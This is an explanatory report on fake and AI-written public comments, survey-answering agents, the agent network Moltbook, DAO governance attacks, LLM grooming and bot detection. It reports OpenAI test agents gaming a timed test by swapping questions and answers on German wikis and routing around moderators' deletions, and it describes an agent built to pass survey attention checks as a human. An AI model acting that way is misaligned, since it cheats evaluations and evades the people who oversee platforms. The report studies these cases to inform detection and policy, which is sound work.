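Several public consultations have received floods of comments, and investigators have shown that millions of the comments in one of them were fake. That was in 2017, before language models could write convincing comments. In newer cases, officials have found false names and suspicious patterns but have rarely been able to show that AI wrote the comments or that the flood changed a decision. For opinion surveys, the main evidence is a demonstration that an AI agent can pass as a human respondent.

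### How US agencies take comments

Before a US federal agency makes a regulation, it must generally publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, and respond to the comments when it issues the final rule. People can file comments, even anonymously, on the government website Regulations.gov. The agency must consider every relevant point but need not change the rule in response to each, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. A comment period is therefore not a vote, and one comment that finds an error in the agency's cost estimate can matter more than 10,000 that simply object.

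The number of comments still matters because campaigners and politicians cite it as evidence of public opinion, and it is easy to dominate. Of ten tax proposals that GAO picked at random, five had 11 comments or fewer, including one with none. If the 200 agents from the town forum had each filed one comment on each proposal, they would have outnumbered everyone else on nine of the ten.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, distinguishes three problems. Mass comments are large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments, often from an organised campaign. Computer-generated comments are written by software. Malattributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them or does not exist. A comment can be all three at once, but each problem can also occur without the others. If 5,000 union members sign the same letter,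 their comments are neither computer-generated nor malattributed. Someone who writes a single letter and signs a neighbour's name has submitted a malattributed comment without using software.

### Net neutrality in 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. These stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Almost 22 million comments arrived by the deadline and another three million afterwards. Only about 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the system in the same second.

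The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal funded by the largest broadband companies. Firms hired to recruit supporters instead attached real people's names to comments without their consent. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about this. Another 9.3 million comments opposed repeal under false identities. One college student submitted more than seven million of these, using software and invented names.

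The commission repealed the rules even though more of the fake comments opposed repeal than supported it, so the number of fakes on each side evidently did not decide the outcome. But the fakes still misrepresented the people whose names were used without permission, and anyone who cited the totals as public opinion was citing mostly fake comments.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concludes that such comments were not a crisis for US rulemaking, and reports no evidence of widespread harm to the substance of rules. Its interviews with agency staff took place in 2020, when many campaigns could still be identified by their repeated text.

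### Can officials tell who wrote a comment?

Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model could remove that clue. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), he had a program write and submit 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal website accepted all of them, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments it received. When Weiss asked people to sort a sample of comments into human and machine-written, they did no better than guessing. He later withdrew the fakes so that they would not affect the decision.

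In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent more than 30,000 advocacy emails to about 7,000 state legislators, an experiment they describe in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). Students wrote some of the emails, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's.

The machine-written emails drew about 11% fewer replies than those written by people, which suggests that some offices noticed something wrong with them. Still, GPT-3 did nearly as well as people, and today's models write far better. A reply shows only that an office thought an email worth answering, or that it answers everything, not that the legislator changed position. But replies take staff time, and at these rates an office that received 1,000 machine-written emails would write 154 replies.

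### Southern California's 20,000 emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, received about 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. In June 2025 its board rejected the plan 7–5. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency judged the emails suspect after examining their wording and technical data. The agency then contacted roughly 175 of the senders to ask whether they had written the emails. Five replied, and three said they had not.

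Three denials are good evidence that some of the emails carried names without permission, but they are almost no help in estimating how many. The share of false emails among those checked could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 170 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 99%, if none had. Across 20,000 emails, that would mean between about 340 and 19,800 false ones, even assuming that the 175 checked were typical.

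The five replies alone do not narrow the range much. Even if they were a random sample of all senders, the share of false emails could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They were probably not random, because someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending an email.

The denials also do not establish who or what wrote the text. The agency did not conclude that AI had generated the emails, and CiviClick, the advocacy-software company that critics linked to them, denies wrongdoing. Planning Magazine reports that many people believe the emails affected the vote. One changed vote would have produced a tie, but proving that the emails had an effect would take evidence that a board member would otherwise have voted differently.

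Similar suspicions have arisen elsewhere. In northern California, residents have reportedly denied making comments attributed to them about pollution rules, and the environmental group Sierra Club has called for an investigation. In North Carolina, county commissioners received several similar emails supporting a gas pipeline and suspected a larger campaign. Dylan Plummer, who advises the Sierra Club on campaigns, warned Planning Magazine that AI-written comments make all comments less credible. If so, people who write their own letters would lose influence even if officials read every one.

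### Washington State's disputed sign-ins

The public evidence cannot fully settle the dispute over online sign-ins against Washington's proposed tax on incomes above $1 million. In February 2026, 61,359 sign-ins opposed the tax at its Senate hearing and 115,028 at its House hearing, according to the radio station KVI. KUOW reported that about 19,000 supported it at the Senate hearing. KVI added the two opposition totals and reported more than 170,000 people, but anyone who signed in for both hearings would be counted twice.

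Some people were falsely listed as opponents. They included Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the tax, and a former Democratic congressman, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026). A union official learned that someone had signed him in as an opponent at 4:32 a.m.

Invest in Washington Now, a campaign group that supported the millionaires tax, said in *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* that it had confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins. It also counted 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing. It conceded that some of these might be different people with common names, but said that some names appeared 50 or even 100 times.

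April Berg, who chairs the House Finance Committee, spoke of "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data" in a statement from Washington State House Democrats, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax*. Her staff had searched the list for repeated names after nearly 200 people complained, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines fraud with duplicates, and someone might submit the form twice simply because they weren't sure it had worked the first time.

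John Braun, the Republican leader in the Washington Senate, called the claim that bots were responsible false and insulting, and his caucus pointed to the system's safeguards against bots. After the first hearing, Braun had said that duplicates were a small percentage and appeared on both sides. But safeguards against bots do not stop a person from typing someone else's name, and The Spokesman-Review found no apparent check that the details people entered were accurate.

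Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a post by an independent blogger, examined whether false entries could explain the size of the opposition. It analysed 123,289 sign-ins for the House hearing, downloaded the evening before. The author counted each name once and excluded names that appeared only overnight, which left 90,408 opponents and 9,112 supporters, a ratio of about ten to one.

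The overnight entries looked odd on both sides. Among opponents, about 2,800 names appeared only at night, over five nights. Among supporters, 934 sign-ins arrived in five hours early on 20 February, and 807 of those names never appeared during the day. None of the 934 names was repeated, although the author's simulations predicted about 60 repeats. The author suspected that someone had worked from a prepared list.

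These tests are weaker than they look. Most people have no reason to sign in twice, so a person who signed in once at 2 a.m. would be missing from the daytime list. The prediction of 60 repeats has a similar problem, because it comes from daytime data in which some people had signed in more than once. If 934 real supporters had each signed in once, there might have been very few repeats. The overnight burst of activity is harder to explain, though a message to a group's members might produce one.

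The estimate of 90,000 opponents is also limited because the author did the analysis quickly and could not verify anyone's identity. A false name entered during the day would count as real. Still, the result shows that neither duplicates nor overnight entries can account for most of the opposition. The majority would disappear only if more than 80,000 of the remaining opposing names were false, and confirmed false names number in the hundreds at most.

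The House clerk opened an inquiry on 23 February and promised improvements to the system. Berg said the next day that the inquiry was continuing and that the Attorney General's office knew about the allegations. Neither statement identified a culprit. The public list of sign-ins contains no internet addresses, so outsiders cannot trace the entries.

Reid Wilson (2026) reported in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system, but the sign-ins do not prove that. Registering a position takes little more than a name and contact details, so an ordinary script or a few paid workers could do it. The form included a test meant to block automated programs, but commercial services have people solve such tests for $1 to $3 per 1,000, so solving them for all 934 overnight entries would have cost less than $3.

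Even an accurate list would not have measured public opinion. KUOW notes that sign-ins better indicate how well interest groups can organise their supporters, and 90,000 people are only about 1% of the state's population. The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026) reports that opponents later turned in more than 500,000 signatures for a measure to repeal the tax, nearly double the number needed to put it on the November ballot. Those signatures are much stronger evidence of widespread opposition because officials check them against voter records, but they still don't show what most voters wanted.

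### AI agents that answer surveys

Supporters of the Washington tax cited polls showing support above 60%. Polls are normally a better guide than sign-ins because pollsters try to survey a representative group instead of counting whoever turns up. But many polls now recruit people online and pay them a small sum for each survey, which gives an operator of AI agents the opportunity to submit fake responses and a financial motive to do so.

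Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answers online surveys. The agent adopts a persona with a particular age, education and background, and answers consistently with it. It also pauses as if to read, and occasionally makes typing mistakes and corrects them. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions that pollsters include to catch bots and careless respondents. A typical check tells respondents to choose a particular answer, an instruction that someone who isn't reading will miss.

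Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Each fake response would have cost about five cents to produce, and a survey might pay $1.50 for it, so an operator could make money from faking responses even with no interest in the election.

Few fake responses were needed because the leads were small. Suppose a poll of 1,500 people finds 720 for one candidate, 705 for another and 75 undecided. The leader is ahead by 15 people, so adding 16 fake supporters of the other candidate would put that candidate ahead. But random sampling alone could easily move a lead in such a poll by five percentage points, so a careful reader would call the race a tie both with and without the fakes. Giving the trailing candidate a five-point lead would take about 95 fakes, which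 would still cost less than $5 at five cents each.

Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how many real survey respondents are agents or show that anyone has flipped the result of a published poll. The risk depends on how pollsters recruit respondents. An operator can sign up 95 personas for an open online panel, but cannot easily enter them in a survey that invites people at randomly chosen home addresses.

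### Comments to the tax authorities

In August 2023, the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service proposed a regulation on transactions in cryptocurrencies and other digital assets. The proposal drew 44,821 comments. GAO confirmed that some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear. A proposal on clean hydrogen in December 2023 drew 29,989 comments, but officials attributed that total to interest groups that had given their members templates.

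Template letters are easier to handle than AI-written comments because staff can group identical text. IRS officials told GAO that AI produces a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point. The IRS has software that finds near-duplicates, but has used it on only about five proposals and sometimes finds it slower than sorting by hand. The IRS cannot identify comments written with AI. Officials said they must consider every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it.

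Neither flood substantially delayed the regulations. Officials told GAO that they had enough staff at the time, so these cases show that the agency had extra work, but they don't show that it missed important points. The comments also arrived years before personal agents such as Muse could file forms for millions of users. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury refused, saying that its existing guidelines drew on long experience and were deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments.

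### When is an AI-written comment still a person's own?

A comment can reasonably count as someone's own if they hold the view it expresses, know what it says and have agreed to send it under their name. Who chose the words matters less, since people have long signed letters that a lawyer, a relative or a campaign group drafted.

A high-street shopkeeper who speaks little English could tell an AI agent in Polish that her suppliers would have nowhere to unload if the street closed. The agent could then write a page to the council in English, and she could check a translation before sending it. Although a machine wrote every sentence, the council would learn something true from a person the closure would affect. Without the agent, it might hear only from residents with good English and time to respond.

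Online consultations already help people who cannot attend a meeting because of shift work, caring responsibilities or a disability, as the planning consultant Kelly Hickler told Planning Magazine. AI can also help people who can reach the form but would struggle to fill it in. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, worries that officials will no longer be able to judge how much people care by the effort they make. But effort was always an unfair measure, because spending an evening writing is harder for a nurse on night shifts than for a retired solicitor, so the old counts left out people who cared just as much.

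It would be harder to call the comment the shopkeeper's own if she had not read it. Language models can add reasons their users never gave, or invent facts. If the agent had made up a £10,000 loss during the last roadworks, she would have unknowingly signed false evidence. Planning Magazine also mentions a British service that lets people register an objection to housing projects and then sends it automatically to every project under review. Such an objection accurately reports that a person dislikes new housing, but that person may never have heard of the site.

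The clearest limit on helping people write comments is that they must give permission for anything sent in their name. A comment sent under Hunt's name without her knowledge would have misrepresented her even if she had agreed with it, which she did not. A tool can help people write without allowing this by requiring the user to approve each comment before it is sent.

Inflated counts remain a problem even when every comment is genuine, as when an advocacy group lends its supporters an agent to help them comment. Officials should judge an argument on its evidence, however many times it is repeated. The number of people who sent it is also useful, provided they are real and officials remember how little effort it took them to object.

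There is therefore good reason to accept AI help when one person uses it to say something they mean. But officials see only the finished comment, and the shopkeeper's may look exactly like one from an invented shopkeeper. Identity checks could tell them apart, but Hickler warns that people may stay away if a consultation demands too much personal information. Those who stay away will include some of the people AI was supposed to help.

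Officials differ on which comments count as AI-generated. California's SB 1159, which Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, would specify that AI systems are not "members of the public" under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws. It would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, but leaves open whether the shopkeeper's page counts as hers or her agent's. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defined a computer-generated comment as one that software both writes and submits in place of a person. The shopkeeper's page would not meet that definition because she submitted it herself.

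### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9643, takes a broader view and would count her comment as computer-generated if software had produced most of its substance. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), federal agencies would have to:

- verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
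- work out, where practicable, which comments belong to a mass campaign, and label them publicly;
- adopt and publish a policy on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments.

The first duty concerns who submits a comment, not who writes it. The shopkeeper would pass if she submitted the comment herself, but might fail if she approved the text and let her agent submit it. The bill does not require agencies to label computer-generated comments as such. It also says it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, which it calls a vital part of the process.

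The bill would do little about false names. A worker could type 1,000 stolen names into the form and pass the check for being human each time. The label for mass comments would catch some of these comments if they were "substantively identical". That wording could cover one argument phrased 1,000 different ways, but agencies would need software that groups comments by meaning. The IRS rarely uses even the text-matching tools it has.

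As introduced, the bill would also have let agencies post a single example of a mass comment with a count of the people who sent it. This would save readers from scrolling through thousands of copies, but it could hide small differences between them, such as a local detail that one person added. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, offered a replacement text that leaves this option out (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643*, 2026).

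The bill grew out of recommendations by the Administrative Conference, and an earlier version had support from both parties in committee in March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024). That version passed the House in May 2024, according to the office of its sponsor, Congressman Clay Higgins (2024). Higgins introduced the current version in July 2026 and told the committee that he had changed the language to address Democrats' concerns, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). But all 24 votes in favour came from Republicans and all 19 against came from Democrats, according to Legis1.

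The committee voted on 22 July to advance an amended bill towards the full House, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

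## Can agents gain influence faster than institutions respond?

Agents can gain a following in days, while official inquiries can take months and new laws can take years. But fast growth rarely lasts. On Moltbook, a large social network for AI agents, it ended within weeks of launch.

Influence tends to build on itself. When followers repost what an account writes, more people see the account and may follow it too. Many forums also give accounts with high scores extra powers, such as hiding other people's posts, which an operator can use to help its other accounts. Agents can also post at all hours, and Schroeder and colleagues expect this constant presence to let swarms settle into communities and slowly shift how members talk.

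In a simple model, an operator's influence doubles every week. If moderators take ten weeks to act, it grows 1,024-fold. If they act one week sooner, it grows half as much, 512-fold. If they instead halve the growth rate from the start, so that influence doubles every two weeks, it grows 32-fold in ten weeks. To get the same result without slowing growth, they would have to act after five weeks.

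Real growth levels off as an operator runs out of people to win over. Suppose the agents on the town forum start with 10 followers among its 1,000 members. Growth of 1,024-fold would give them 10,240 followers, which is impossible. If their growth rate instead falls in proportion to the share of members who don't yet follow them, then after *t* weeks:

followers = 1,000 / (1 + 99/2ᵗ)

The agents would have 75 followers after three weeks, 139 after four, 838 after nine and 912 after ten. Acting a week sooner nearly halves their following early on, but makes little difference once most of the forum follows them. Halving the growth rate would leave them with 244 followers after ten weeks instead of 912. Growth could also stop much earlier, since some members will never follow a stranger's account and others will lose interest.

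### Moltbook's rise and decline

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a network of forums, much like Reddit, where only AI agents are supposed to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. The network soon reported 1.5 million, but the security company Wiz examined its database and found only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, because the site had no rate limit on sign-ups. The site also didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

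The database was open to anyone who found a key in the website's code. Wiz used this access to edit a live post, and warned that the flaw cast doubt on the posts, votes and reputation scores from that period. The agent count on Moltbook's home page kept growing anyway, and later passed 2.8 million, as *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records. Six weeks after the launch, Meta was buying the network, according to Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

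Activity, by contrast, fell sharply after the launch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which first analysed the network in February and now covers its first eight months, found about 185,000 agents that had ever posted or commented. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than nine-tenths. By early October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day. A projection based on the first weeks' growth would have greatly overestimated later activity.

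Attention was very unequal. Fewer than 0.5% of posts received about 62% of all comments, and an earlier analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. Agents also posted more after receiving many upvotes, according to *MoltNet* (2026). But attention to any one post faded fast. For each comment it already had, a ten-hour-old post gained new comments at no more than a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. De Marzo and colleagues note that attention to human-written posts on Twitter faded in much the same way.

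Voting on Moltbook differed more from that on human forums. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Only 0.31% of Moltbook's votes were downvotes, so an agent risked little by posting constantly. *Form Without Function* (2026) concludes that the votes are a poor indicator of quality. Agents also rarely formed relationships. When one commented on another's post, the second did the same in return in about 1% of cases, according to Li, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. An agent could therefore collect a high score without gaining a loyal following.

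### Who was directing the agents?

Li tried to separate agents that acted alone from those that people were prompting. Moltbook's agents normally check the site on a schedule, every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that an owner's prompting would make those intervals irregular. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human influence. The rest fell in between. The themes that made Moltbook famous, such as agents' claims to be conscious and their invented religion, did not start with any clearly autonomous account.

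Timing is only indirect evidence. An owner can schedule advertisements every four hours, and an agent can post irregularly because someone switched off its computer. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li takes as a sign that people were running them. But Li also reports an unusually high share of regular accounts over the first few days and attributes it to automated agents returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

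De Marzo and colleagues think there was too much activity for people to have directed each exchange. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people still write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. These views are compatible, since an agent may write every comment without help and still promote whatever its owner told it to.

Platforms may have little time to respond to a flood of comments. In Li's initial data, four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments, nearly all on 5 February. Moderators who took two days to respond would have acted after the flood ended. The four accounts commented on new posts after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. Li believes one person ran all four, although their comments were varied enough to suggest several operators. Their share later fell to 0.5%, which Li credits to action by the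 platform. Over the first eight months, spam bots flooded only 0.8% of posts, but those posts held about half of the comments De Marzo and colleagues collected.

### How agents settle on conventions

Agents can also influence other agents, which matters more as people let agents read and choose for them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a game much like the one Centola and colleagues ran with people. Instead of naming a face, each agent tried to pick the same letter as its partner from a list of ten. Each group had 24 agents running on the same language model, and each agent could see its last five encounters.

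With three of the four models, the groups had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no preference when tested alone. The preference emerged during the game because agents reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on which letter had succeeded.

The researchers then gave groups only two letters, started them in full agreement on one, and added committed agents that always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure represents one committed agent in a group of 48. With another model, groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

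The 25% that tipped Centola's human groups is therefore a poor guide to how many agents it would take. An operator could download a model and find out in advance which conventions are easiest to overturn. But the models tested are now at least two years old, and picking a letter is very different from holding a political view. Ashery and colleagues also did not test groups of different models, though most real networks would mix them.

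In a 2026 case outside the laboratory, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis. The agents were supposed to look up statistics for a timed test, but they used the wikis to pass one another questions and answers. They made about 15,000 edits between 24 May and 22 June. The main wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

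The wikis kept every edit, so De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, could reconstruct what each agent could see before it wrote. Agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how often each option appeared in what they could see. If a page accounted for a fifth of the latest 100 edits, an agent joining an existing page chose it about a fifth of the time. A page's recent activity influenced these agents much more than the number of agents that had already used it, which would favour an operator whose accounts post constantly.

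When the wording on a page conflicted with the wording in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. A typical agent lasted only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so no long-standing members defended older habits. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer later agents without access to their underlying models. They did not test this by planting text, and they could not see what each agent read. People who remember how a forum used to work may be harder to steer than these agents.

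### Token votes and waiting periods

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) lets members vote with digital tokens and uses software to carry out their decisions. Members with more tokens usually have more votes. In April 2022, someone took over a DAO called Beanstalk by using a very short loan to gain a majority of the votes. The attack shows that a takeover can succeed when software acts on a vote before people can respond, although it didn't need AI or thousands of accounts.

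Beanstalk ran a digital currency meant to hold a steady value. Its rules allowed an emergency change after 24 hours if holders of two-thirds of the voting power approved it. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine but would in fact send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
2. After 24 hours, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which needs no security because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction.
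3. The attacker used the money to gain about 80% of the voting power.
4. The emergency function counted the votes and carried out the proposal immediately.
5. The attacker repaid the loan and kept what was left.

The last four steps took place in a single transaction. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the development team Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million. The team received an alert immediately and switched off voting, but the money was already gone. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on these organisations, puts the total damage at about $182 million.

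Beanstalk's waiting period gave members a day to study the proposal but no time to react once the attacker had a majority. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) attributes the attack's success to the lack of any delay between acquiring tokens and voting with them. Requiring voters to hold their tokens for even an hour before voting makes a flash loan useless, because the loan must be repaid within one transaction. A delay between the vote and its execution gives members time to block a decision or withdraw their money. Beanstalk later required several people to approve changes jointly.

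Waiting periods only help if someone is watching. Members of another organisation, Indexed Finance, had time to outvote one attacker and bargain with a second, who settled for about $10,000. *SoK* still credits luck, because the first attacker had bought too few tokens. At Synthetify, proposals stayed open for seven days, but in 2023 an attacker submitted more than 20 junk proposals over two months to check whether anyone would notice. Nobody else voted, so the attacker hid a theft in another proposal and passed it unopposed. Across 26 organisations the survey examined, an average of only 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes.

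AI agents that vote on members' behalf could fill some of this gap, since they can read every proposal. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 real proposals and found that its choices closely matched the actual results. This is encouraging for routine votes, but the most important votes may be those where the majority is wrong or someone has bought the outcome.

Several organisations also tried AI delegates. The platform Event Horizon had more than 200 agents at its peak, handling over $204 million in delegated votes, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. In its *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, the blockchain project NEAR planned to let members inspect its delegates' reasoning and rate their votes. But this first wave collapsed between September 2025 and March 2026. The company x23.ai had provided AI tools to 29 organisations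 before it shut down. If such delegates return and most run on the same model, an attacker might win thousands of votes with one proposal that deceives that model.

### Influence stored in AI systems

An operator can also try to use chatbots to reach people who never see its accounts. Chatbots learn from text automatically collected from the web, and many also search the web before answering. If an operator publishes the same false story on hundreds of sites, a chatbot might later repeat it to someone who trusts the chatbot more than any of those sites. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming". Deleting the pages would not remove what a model had already learned from them.

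The best-known suspected example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web addresses. Its sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which Schroeder and colleagues see as a sign that the network publishes mainly for crawlers. This is evidence of the network's purpose, but it does not show how often chatbots repeat its claims.

The results of an audit that measures this will depend heavily on the questions auditors ask. If they ask about an obscure false story that only the network has covered, a chatbot may find no other account and repeat it. If they ask about the war in Ukraine in general, the chatbot will find many reliable reports and may never mention the network. One group of auditors could therefore find a serious problem and another almost none, and both could be accurate. Judging the harm also requires knowing how often ordinary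 users ask about such obscure stories.

How long it takes to fix a repeated falsehood also depends on where the chatbot got it. If the chatbot found it in a web search, the company can block the site and the problem may disappear the same day. If the model learned it in training, the company may have to correct the model or train a new one. An audit that only counts false answers doesn't identify the source, so a company can't use it to estimate how long a repair will take.

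### How long do responses take?

Platforms can respond within hours once they know about a problem, while investigations and legislation have taken years:

| Problem | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---:|
| Moltbook's open database | The platform secured it after Wiz's first message | About 3 hours |
| Suspicious overnight sign-ins in Washington State | The House clerk opened an inquiry | 3 days |
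| Agents' pages on the German wikis | A moderator deleted a typical page | About 15 days |
| Agents' use of the German wikis | Researchers made it public after the editing stopped | 74 days |
| Fake net neutrality comments | New York's Attorney General published the findings | About 4 years |
| Mass comments to US agencies | Congress has yet to pass a bill that first cleared a committee in March 2024 | Over 2½ years so far |

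The times are measured from different starting points. Moltbook's three hours are counted from Wiz's first message, which came three days after the network opened. Still, the times differ enough to matter in the doubling model. Influence that doubles weekly grows by about 1% in three hours, a little over fourfold in 15 days and about 1,500-fold in 74 days. Over four years, the model gives impossibly large numbers, because an operator would have reached everyone it could long before then.

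On the wikis, the moderator was too slow to keep up with the agents. When the editing stopped on 22 June, 292 of the 4,024 pages had been deleted and had not reappeared. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one agent responded to the deletions by posting directions to a backup page. The editing ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, so the researchers who uncovered it inferred that staff had shut the agents down. If so, the company was able to immediately stop the editing that the moderator had spent weeks cleaning up.

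Platforms can also change the behaviour of agents they do not run. *Form Without Function* reports that strict limits on Moltbook changed agents' behaviour overnight, while agents mostly ignored gentler guidance. But a platform can't respond to a campaign it has not noticed, and the campaign's operator has good reason to hide it.

A new law will usually come too late to stop the campaign that prompted it, but it can speed up the response to the next one. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. No US law required OpenAI to disclose what happened on the wikis, according to Nolan. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when.

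## Can coordinated AI accounts be detected?

Investigators can find some coordinated AI accounts, mainly by looking for groups that behave more alike than independent people would. They don't know how many they miss, and a detector sensitive enough to catch a subtle campaign also flags many real people.

Detection can mean judging whether a machine wrote a text, whether software runs an account, or whether several accounts are acting together, and the answers can differ. The high-street shopkeeper's comment to the council was machine-written, but the objection was her own. If a hired worker writes and posts by hand as 50 invented residents, neither the text nor the accounts are automated, but the residents' agreement is fake.

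### Judging a text

People are bad at detecting machine-written text. In research on this, they were right 50–52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Detection software works better on long texts. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable, so many detectors use a language model to score how predictable each token (a word or part of a word) is, then average the scores. This average typically varies about 4.5 times as much for a 10-token post as for a 200-token passage, because the variation shrinks with the square root of the length.

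Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how passage length affects detection in encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They set three detectors to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. The best one then caught 59% of machine-written passages of 200 tokens, but only 10.5% of those with ten. When they applied the cut-off for long passages to ten-token ones, the same detector wrongly flagged 29% of human texts. Another detector wrongly flagged only 1%, but at that setting it would have missed nearly all the machine-written passages. The machine-written passages came from small, older models, so these figures may overstate how well the detectors work.

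How often a detector mistakes human writing for machine-written text depends on the kind of writing as well as its length. At 50 tokens, the same cut-off wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. Janga and Zhan did not test writing by non-native speakers, but they cite earlier findings that several detectors tend to mistake it for machine-written text. They recommend against making decisions about individuals based on a short-text detector alone.

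In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in short messages, averaging 136 characters. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written message as more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Existing detectors scored 0.60–0.70. Detectors that the researchers trained on their own data reached 0.97, but only about 0.72 on posts from a separate collection of real AI-run Twitter accounts. A detector that learns the patterns in one set of machine-written posts can evidently do much worse on another.

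Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not identify deceit. People use AI to translate or tidy up their own writing, and openly labelled bots post AI-written text without misleading anyone about who is speaking.

### Judging an account

An account's history offers evidence that a single post lacks. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested both kinds of evidence on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A detector that used details such as an account's age, followers and profile scored an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used text. When Katyal altered the bots' text to look more human, the text detector got worse, but the account-based detector was essentially unaffected.

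The accounts predate modern language models, though, and the human accounts were unusually easy to recognise. Twitter had verified 46% of them but only 1% of the bots, and the bots were about 1,000 days newer on average. A real person who had recently joined and had few followers would look much more like the bots than the human accounts.

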